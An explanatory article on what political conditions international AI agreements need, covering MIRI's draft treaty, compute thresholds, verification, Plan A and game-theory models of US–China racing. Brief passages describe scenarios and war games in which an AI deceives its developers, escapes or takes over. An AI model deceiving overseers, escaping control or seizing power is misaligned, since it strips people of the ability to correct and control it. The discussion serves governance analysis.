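# Political preconditions for international AI agreements in AI safety plans

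## What kinds of agreement AI safety plans rely on

An international AI agreement is any arrangement between states, binding or not, that limits or pools the development of artificial intelligence. Several plans for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced AI depend on such an agreement. The concern behind them is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could escape human control or give overwhelming power to whoever owns it. The plans call for governments to slow AI development, pause it, or take it over jointly.

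A single government could do some of this alone, such as licensing AI companies or forbidding them certain work, but it cannot bind companies abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the present frontier (the most capable models of the day), and superintelligence may be much further off.

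Companies already face the same pressure from each other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes AI developers as racers who want to slow down, or claim to, but cannot because the others would overtake them. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, both favoured a slower pace but voiced concern about whether an international agreement was feasible. A national law can solve this problem for companies in one country, but it does not end the race between countries.

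Some safety plans don't depend on agreements with other states. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States might control frontier AI through domestic law alone, "at least in the short term", if export controls on chips preserved its lead and very strong cybersecurity prevented theft of its trained models.

### What each kind obliges states to do

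"Treaty" and "declaration" describe how firmly states commit themselves, while "pause" and "joint project" describe what they commit to. States could agree to a pause through a treaty or through a mere declaration.

A treaty binds its parties under international law, and a new government inherits the duties its predecessor accepted, but no world police force enforces them. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI treaty, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A political declaration records a shared view or intention and creates no legal duty. For example, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China joined, expressed common concern about advanced AI but required nobody to limit anything. Because governments can usually adopt such a text without asking their legislatures and drop it without giving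 notice, declarations are easy to get but are a poor guide to what a government would give up.

A pause is an agreed halt or cap on the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Each state has to restrain its own companies, laboratories and armed forces. The pause need not cover the use of existing models or work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars, both of which Scher and colleagues would allow. Proposals differ on how long a pause should last and how it should end, so two governments that both call for one may have very different agreements in mind. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

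In a joint project, several states own or govern a single AI development effort that replaces their competing national ones. They would have to contribute money, chips and scientists, and close or subordinate their own programmes, which is harder. Finke thinks this might take unprecedented coordination, and observes that a successful project could become powerful relative to any single member. A joint project can also follow a pause. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt they propose.

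### From first interest to lasting membership

Governments will seek an agreement only if their leaders believe that the danger of AI outweighs what they would lose in economic growth, and perhaps military advantage, by holding back its development. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or more, and says that beliefs this strong persuaded states to accept nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive.

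Negotiating with a rival requires some trust. Each side must think the other might keep its word, and that the terms will protect it if the other does not. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement, so an American president would have to want the deal enough to accept that loss.

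Most major treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, not when it signs. Ratification often follows a vote in the state's legislature. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate. An agreement therefore needs domestic support from enough legislators, along with any companies and voters who back them.

Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors checking compliance would at first need continuing physical access to AI chips. A government would therefore have to admit a rival's officials, or officials the rival trusts, to sites it guards for commercial and military reasons. Many governments that favour a limit in principle might balk at this.

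Some states will stay outside an AI agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. The first two have since tested nuclear weapons, and most observers believe Israel has them too. Members of an AI agreement would need to be willing to win such states over or stop them, and to accept the burden of doing so. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers failed. That assumes the two powers would pursue the same policy for years.

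Finally, members have to stay in the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty as its terms allow or with the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a party may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Most of the arms treaties that Finke surveyed let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a pact with Moscow. President Bush cited the threat of missile attack by terrorists and rogue states, none of them parties to the treaty. An AI agreement that fails to deal with non-members could lose members in a similar way. Finke thinks one likely reason for abandoning a limit is that a non-member gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members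 have.

In practice, what governments expect at later steps affects how they act at earlier ones. A president who expects the legislature to refuse has little reason to negotiate seriously, and a state that could never admit inspectors may find it easier to say that the danger is exaggerated.

### FLOP thresholds and the chips behind them

Many proposals cap the amount of computation used in training rather than a model's capability, because capability is hard to measure and can be observed only after the model exists. Training a model involves performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data. Each is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a FLOP threshold sets the total that a single training run may use. A run on *n* chips that each perform *r* operations per second for *t* seconds uses *n* × *r* × *t* FLOP.

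Scher and colleagues suggest forbidding training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to ban new training runs on the scale of GPT-4's and those of other existing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took 4 × 10^24. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is 5 × 10^26, which it marks as speculative.

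Such a rule can be checked at all because large training runs need so many chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so one chip would need about sixty years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 operations. A training run of GPT-4's size takes about 5,000 H100s for a hundred days, and one of Grok 4's estimated size takes more than 100,000 for the same period. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at any unmonitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the upper threshold.

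A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues report that, on past trends, the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a run at the threshold would achieve what once took nine times as much computation. Finke accepts that a limit on computation alone would therefore not pause AI development. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on better algorithms too, although they say they are not excited about doing so, and such research is much more uncomfortable to police than hardware.

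Hardware is easier to track because few firms can make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a description of how lasers strike droplets of molten tin sixty thousand times a second to produce the light that prints the circuits. Making this process work even once took decades of research. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through this supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

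Smugglers still divert chips from the supply chain. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The amount of computing capacity to track is also growing fast. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

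### Who would have to agree

Every version puts the United States and China first. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American companies also have the most capable models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

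How far behind China is depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the best downloadable models with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the strongest downloadable model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six or seven months behind the closed frontier.

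The gap between publicly released American and Chinese models is therefore between three and seven months. The real gap may be wider because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A Chinese developer might also take longer than that to catch up if the Americans stopped, because it has many fewer chips and could no longer learn from new American advances. Even so, there is no evidence in these figures that the United States could stop alone for years and remain ahead.

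China's government would also have to restrain more companies than the US government would. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens of developers in China. China would have to make all of them comply with any agreement it signed, including firms that few people abroad have heard of.

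A limit enforced through chips needs the cooperation of the United States and China, and also of the states at the supply chain's chokepoints, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. China has its own leverage. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, it possesses about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originates there. Stewart nonetheless reports that a disruption would hurt China more than the United States. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US policy on technology controls as undecided between deal-making with China and robust enforcement. Farrell warns that when everyone tries to use such chokepoints, everyone becomes less secure. A chip-tracking treaty would ask these same governments to use their control over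 the supply chain for shared inspection instead of against each other.

### Can compliance be checked, and will states consent?

An international AI agreement requires technical means of detecting cheating and the political will to allow checks and act on what they reveal. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They judge that many AI agreements could probably be verified even if the need came very soon, but their study assumes "substantial political will" among decision-makers. That assumption is reasonable in a technical study, but a plan for surviving advanced AI also has to address whether states will have that will.

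Most of the verification mechanisms Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research before anyone can use them. In the meantime, they propose relying on inspectors, who could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras now. Governments would therefore have to let foreigners see more while the technology is limited. Better tools would make an agreement politically easier to accept, and Scher and Thiergart note that good verification has helped bring agreements about before.

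No tool can make governments willing to act on evidence of a violation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later. Many of the treaty's members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation. North Korea kept its weapons even though its conduct was widely known.

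## What the plans ask of governments and what they leave unsaid

A plan that needs governments to act implies predictions about politics, even where its writers do not state them. Scher and colleagues are unusually open about theirs in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues admit that "there does not yet exist the political will" to adopt it, and they kept that admission when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

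### How much will MIRI's agreement would take

The ban would cover models of a size companies already train, so governments would have to stop an existing business. This is harder than forbidding something nobody has built yet.

The lower threshold affects much smaller organisations. Sixteen H100 chips reach it in about two weeks. A university or start-up with that much hardware would need official approval for any run longer than that, and each member state would need someone to judge the requests.

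Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They would let negotiators change the limits before and after the agreement takes effect. This makes the agreement easier to sign, although members could keep bargaining over the limits for as long as it lasts. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement. Only a small number of states would need to consent to changes, which would let the coalition react quickly but give most members little say in the rules.

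Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing these people. They note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. They concede that their proposal has drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, damage to industry and financial markets, and some new openings for authoritarian abuse.

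### Where MIRI expects the will to come from

Scher and colleagues believe "there would be political will" to act if leaders "understood the extreme risks". Even a 10% chance of human extinction, they argue, should be enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They add that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

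This is good evidence that many experts are worried, and a fair argument about what a consistent government would do, but it is weak evidence about what real governments will do. Most governments accept the scientific account of climate change, yet they have cut emissions more slowly than their own agreed targets require.

A leader might also understand the danger and decide to race anyway. Scher and colleagues give the example of Elon Musk, who has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and still runs a company trying to build superintelligence, apparently because he believes others would build it without him. A president could reason the same way, so understanding the risk is not enough unless each leader also expects the others to stop.

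They do hope for support from people who care little about AI escaping control, since a halt would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment, misuse and war. But these allies might want a different agreement. Someone who mainly fears unemployment would want limits on the use of AI, but MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use.

Scher and colleagues "expect other countries to sign on" once those countries understand the risks better, with rewards and sanctions for the reluctant. This makes the same assumption about roughly 190 more governments, that understanding the risks will lead them to act. If understanding does not lead the United States and China to act, it is unlikely to lead other countries to do so.

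Governments also need to find the political will early. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably be sufficient if adopted soon, but that new ways of developing AI could undermine it. Once someone has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train models, which would require more invasive measures. If leaders need an accident to convince them, it may happen too late or not at all. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance warns that there is no guarantee of a warning shot before a calamity.

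Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects in member countries as examples of what could wreck it. Neither example covers the more ordinary case in which voters elect a president who dislikes the deal.

### A Narrow Path and AI 2027

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, divides the work into phases. In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions and aims for an oversight system "that does not collapse over time". Phase 2 develops the science of controllable AI, assuming the earlier phases have worked.

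The plan promises these results "with correct execution", a phrase that leaves most of the politics unstated, including whether legislatures pass the laws, whether rivals join, and whether later governments keep the system going. Policies could be exactly right for the danger and still have no chance of adoption. States would also have to maintain stability year after year, and no design can guarantee that they will.

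*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a fictional scenario rather than a plan. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the turning point comes when researchers discover that the leading American company's AI has been deceiving them. The evidence that the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, is still speculative. China is only months behind, and in one ending the Americans keep racing.

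In the other ending they slow down. The government pools American computing power to protect the lead, and researchers use the extra time to build a safer AI. The United States makes a deal with China only after it has a superintelligence it can trust, and AIs negotiate much of the deal. The ending therefore shows a small group of Americans accepting a large risk on uncertain evidence, but not how two governments could reach an agreement while each still feared losing the race, which is what a pause would require. It is not a happy ending either, because it leaves enormous power in very few hands.

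### Plan A, the main proposal of 2026

In July 2026 the same forecasters published a scenario that they do recommend. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each government regulates its own companies, but frontier research is public. Each side also keeps the ability to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the recommendation as a deal "between all major world powers", although the deal begins with two of them.

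*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says outright that the scenario assumes America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. The scenario therefore had to justify only China's consent. The argument is that China shares American worries about the speed of change, and that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

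Kokotajlo is more cautious in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks China's leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they believe both. But he tentatively names the United States as the country less likely to end up wanting a deal, because a leader in the race is more likely to think things are going fine. The scenario therefore assumes the consent of the United States, which he considers harder to get than China's.

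The authors have also run about 100 war games, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, and the usual result is a race. Sometimes the American and Chinese players agree on a drastic shutdown, often after an AI has escaped, and by then it is usually too late. Only about ten games tested Plan A, and the organisers told those players at the start that the two governments had informally agreed to try it. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them a new administration later lifted the limits and a misaligned AI took over.

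The Plan A games can't show whether the two governments would agree, because they assumed agreement from the start. The other games do address that question, and their results are discouraging. However, they record what players think leaders would do, and real leaders may become alarmed more slowly or more quickly than the players expect.

The scenario is vague about other states. *Introducing Plan A* describes their participation as a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", and the foreign countries that host key chip factories as client states "kept on very short leashes", a status Taiwan and the Netherlands might not accept. Kokotajlo takes other states more seriously and expects every country with a significant AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain to join within a year or two, but he concedes that the scenario glosses over how those negotiations would go.

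A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement identifies two further assumptions. By 2028, American leaders would have to see AI as a race with China toward superintelligence, though most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. They would also have to leave the AI companies in private hands, although a candidate could win votes by promising to take them over. The second point is serious because a president who feared superintelligence enough to bargain with China over it might well want direct control of it at home.

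Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He defends it as the least bad plan he knows.

### Choosing a plan by the will available

Plan A, the deal just described, is one of five options that the scenario sets out for an American president. Plan D is to do nothing. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead over China to gain a few months for safety work. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to protect that lead. Plan S shuts down AI development altogether. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, names Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, among the forecasters behind the project. Greenblatt's "Plans A, B, C, and D" also sorts plans by how much political will is available.

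Sorting plans this way is useful because it leaves something to do when a treaty is out of reach. In the scenario's versions of Plans B, C and D, the Americans negotiate, but the talks fail because they will not let China verify American compliance.

The choice also depends on how long a deal can last. Kokotajlo would lean toward Plan S if he became convinced that stable agreements could hold for decades. *Introducing Plan A* expresses doubt that they can, citing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States abandoned within three years. A halt of several decades, as in MIRI's draft, therefore requires states to agree on the danger and to behave more consistently than they usually do.

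The campaign group PauseAI wants a summit of national leaders to produce a treaty, and cites polls in which 64–69% of Americans support a pause. But leaders at summits mostly approve what their officials have already negotiated, and voters can tell a pollster they support a pause without giving anything up.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, asks for much less. It wants the US government to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. IFP describes this as creating "option value", meaning it would make a later agreement possible without counting on one. Most of its other advice is about steps the United States can take alone, such as protecting trained models from theft.

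| Plan | What states must do | Is the political condition stated? | Evidence offered | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The US and China halt large training runs and bring in nearly all other states | Yes, and the authors say it is not yet met | Expert surveys; strict precautions against smaller risks | Smaller steps first; pressure on states that refuse |
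| *A Narrow Path* | Pass national laws at once, then build lasting international institutions | Only as "correct execution" | Argument that the policies would be enough | The later phases lose their basis |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The US slows down with China months behind | As an event in the story | Forecasts and war games | The race ending, in which AI takes over |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US and China slow down together and open their research | Yes; good American choices are stipulated | War games; arguments about each side's interests | Rivals destroy the new data centres, and racing may resume |
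| PauseAI's treaty | Leaders agree on a global pause at a summit | Partly | Opinion polls | Long national pauses are unlikely, by its own reasoning |
| IFP's recommendations | The US and China prepare guidelines and verification together | It does not count on a deal | A dialogue already exists | The domestic measures still stand |

### Testing a plan by its assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding out which of a plan's assumptions matter. Planners start from an existing plan and work out what has to be true for it to succeed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how the method grew out of work for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been projecting current trends into a single future. This approach no longer made much sense when the Soviet Union collapsed.

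In this method, an assumption is an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. It is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if plausible events within the planning period could overturn it. Planners look for assumptions that are both, then define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, meant to make the assumption come true, and hedging actions, meant to prepare for its failure.

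Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the terms using a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan fails if the guest won't come, so the assumption that the guest will accept is load-bearing. On a first date, it is also vulnerable. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Booking the table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour today to lend a car, in case one's own breaks down, is a hedging action.

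MIRI's draft depends heavily on the beliefs that leaders will act once they understand the risk and that they will do so in time. Both are open to doubt. The exact figure of 10^24 FLOP matters little to the plan, since negotiators could choose a somewhat different one.

Good signposts for these beliefs are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. A speech about the dangers of AI fails both tests, because a government can give one while racing as fast as it can. Burdensome restrictions on its own companies are better evidence. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about persuading China. He now wishes that Plan A had begun with domestic American regulation, because a government that has already accepted the burdens of regulation is more convincing than one that arrives at a summit with promises. A signpost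 can also be part of an agreement, as in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, where members would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

Several proposals from 2026 are shaping actions, even if they don't use that term. One is IFP's use of the US–China dialogue. Another is Kokotajlo's suggestion to require companies to devote 80% of their computing budget to serving customers and only 20% to research and training, which he guesses now take about half. He thinks this might slow progress by 25–50% and would be fairly easy to check. It would also give officials some practice at inspecting data centres before a treaty depended on such inspections.

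To hedge against a failed assumption, Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world in which it has already failed and working out what one would wish to have done. The scenario's accounts of Plans B, C and D do roughly this for failed negotiations. A plan that describes only a future in which leaders recognize the danger in time gives readers no help with any other future.

*Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, applied the method to rival national strategies, where strong emotions and deep uncertainty also made comparison difficult. But the method does not tell planners how likely an assumption is to hold, and it works less well on some plans. Dewar and colleagues found that the more tentative a plan is, or the less it accounts for limited resources, the less likely it is to reveal its critical trade-offs. Plan A assumes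 an American president with unlimited good sense, so it can reveal little about what a president with ordinary judgment would give up first.

### How the conditions combine

Suppose an agreement depends on four conditions. Rivals must want it and trust each other enough to start, they must accept inspection, governments must win and keep approval at home, and members must win over or stop the states that refuse to join. Suppose each condition has a 60% chance of being met. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances.

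If each of the four conditions has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 13% if they are independent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and 60% if they always hold or fail together. The relationship between the conditions can therefore change the result by a factor of more than four.

The truth may lie in between, because the conditions share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that leaders become seriously afraid of AI, and that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 30% chance if they don't. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now 0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.3^4, or about 33%. If the conditions were independent, every estimate would have to rise from 60% to about 76% to give the same result, so the correlation between the conditions matters as much as the estimates themselves.

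Scher and colleagues expect the same understanding of risk to move the two powers and everyone else, so their theory of political will implies that the preconditions are strongly correlated. This raises the chance that all of them are met, but it also means that nearly all of them fail together if that understanding never comes.

Some conditions may also work against each other. As Kokotajlo says, open research is a concession to China, and Plan A offsets it by locking in an American advantage in computing power. That advantage might persuade senators to vote for an agreement but lead China to reject it. With enough such conflicts, the chance of meeting all four conditions could fall below 13%. It could even be zero, because each condition fails 40% of the time and at least one of the four could fail in every case.

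Estimating the conditions in sequence is therefore safer. If the conditions are A, B, C and D, the chance of all four is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C). A planner who uses this formula has to estimate how likely inspection is once both sides want a deal, which is more useful than estimating how likely it is in general.

Technical plans have the same difficulty. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and notes that all eight are much less likely to hold than any one of them. If eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The essay argues for plans in which alternatives can replace each other. If each of the four political conditions could be met in two independent ways, each with a 60% chance of working, each condition would have an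 84% chance of being met, and all four would be met about half the time. Real alternatives are rarely independent, but even a partial substitute for an unwilling legislature or a reluctant ally could help more than refining the treaty text further.

### Why write a draft before anyone wants it

The planners know that no government has taken up their agreements yet. Scher and colleagues want a measure ready for when leaders decide to act, and hope their draft can serve as an end goal until then. Kokotajlo quotes the saying that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and expects any success to come from people who have prepared and then improvise. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows.

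This argument has some merit. A government in a panic will use whatever is available, and negotiators can save weeks if someone has already worked out what to count and where to look. The effort of drafting is also small compared with the harm it might prevent.

Kokotajlo gives examples of how quickly what is politically possible can change. The Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of Claude, Anthropic's model, over fears that users could get around its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. Both cases support his claim, but governments can also reverse such changes. The wartime alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat, and an administration that reverses itself in a few months can do so again once a treaty becomes inconvenient.

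Friedman's advice concerned policies that one government can adopt alone. An AI treaty needs at least two governments to take up compatible drafts at about the same time, and one government may see a crisis in another country as an opportunity.

Draft agreements also go out of date because algorithms improve. Each year that governments wait, a training run at MIRI's limit will produce a more capable model. Someone would have to keep revising the figures, and lower figures would give more companies and universities a reason to object.

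## How much danger and how much trust a deal between rivals needs

A draft treaty is useful only if each of two rivals would rather hold back than race and expects the other to hold back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how much fear and trust this takes.

### A model of two rivals

Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back on advanced AI or race. If both hold back, each scores 0. If either races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, and each state loses *C* = 100 if it does. A state that races alone gains *G* = 10 from its lead, and the state it leaves behind loses *L* = 20. If both race, neither gets ahead, but both face the risk of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

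| One state's average result | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −20 − 100*p* |
| It races | 10 − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival races, a state does better by 20 if it races too, however great the danger, because holding back would not prevent the catastrophe and would also leave it behind. The danger can therefore change a state's choice only if the rival might hold back. If the rival does hold back, holding back yields 0 and racing yields 10 − 100*p*, so racing is better whenever *p* is below 10%.

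When *p* is below 10%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust that the rival will hold back helps. At *p* = 5%, two racing states each end up with −5 when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Above 10%, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. The choice now depends on *q*, the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Racing saves it *L* if the rival races and costs it *pC* − *G* if the rival holds back. Holding back is worthwhile when *q*(*pC* − *G*) is at least (1 − *q*)*L*, which rearranges to:

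*q* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *pC* − *G*)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will comply at which holding back is worthwhile. At *p* = 20% it is 20 / (20 + 20 − 10), or 67%. At *p* = 50% it is 33%.

Early detection lowers the threshold by reducing *L*, because a state that quickly learns its rival is racing can respond before it falls far behind.

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Trust threshold, *L* = 20 | Trust threshold with early detection, *L* = 5 |
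|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: racing is always better | None: racing is always better |
| 15% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |

At *p* = 20%, cutting *L* from 20 to 5 lowers the threshold as much as raising the danger to 50% would. But detection does not change the 10% cutoff, which is *G* divided by *C* and does not involve *L*, so good inspectors can make up for a lack of trust but not for a lack of fear.

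### Where the cutoff might lie

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, uses a similar model, in which the cutoff is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The cutoff reaches 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. As in the model above, the harm of losing the race does not affect the cutoff. The argument that America cannot stop because a Chinese victory would be terrible is therefore a reason to demand more trust or better detection, but it does not show that mutual restraint is irrational. One reader objects that leaders may value winning more than the essay assumes, since superintelligence might save them personally from ageing and death.

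Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Reaching AGI first is worth *A*, reaching it second is worth *B*, and if either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20%, cooperation can be stable only if *c* is above 18.

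Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Even when the advantage of coming first outweighs the danger, cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady progress brings greater benefits in the meantime. Those benefits matter less as AGI gets closer, so a deal that was easy to keep early on could fail near the end unless fear of the technology had grown by then. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

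In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to make the race a trust dilemma already. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, treaty penalties cannot stop leaders from breaking a deal they would otherwise want to break. These models give similar accounts of how danger changes the choice, but none can establish how great the danger is.

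### Firms, unequal leads and disagreement about the danger

The simple model treats each state as a single actor, but a government may intend to comply and fail to control its companies. At *p* = 15% the threshold is 80%, so a government would still race if it were certain of its rival's good faith but gave the rival only a 75% chance of restraining all its firms. This matters for a country with dozens of AI developers, such as China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that governments also respond to domestic politics, where an election can reward choices that harm the country later.

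Roussel and colleagues also allow one state to be ahead. They assume that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and they measure the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the two states are equal, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what winning requires, their formulas imply that both states race when the harm is below about 1.6 times that value. Both pause, whatever the other does, when the harm is above about 8.9 times that value, and between these thresholds the outcome depends on trust.

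A large lead can change the result. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever each expects the other to do. The laggard is therefore harder to persuade in this model, where being ahead does not make a state less worried. Kokotajlo expects the leader to be harder to persuade.

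These results overstate the prospects for a real halt because the model assumes that a state that "pauses" can still reach superintelligence first, and safely. Pausing in the model is therefore more like careful development than stopping. A state that had actually stopped would have less reason to stay stopped while its rival raced.

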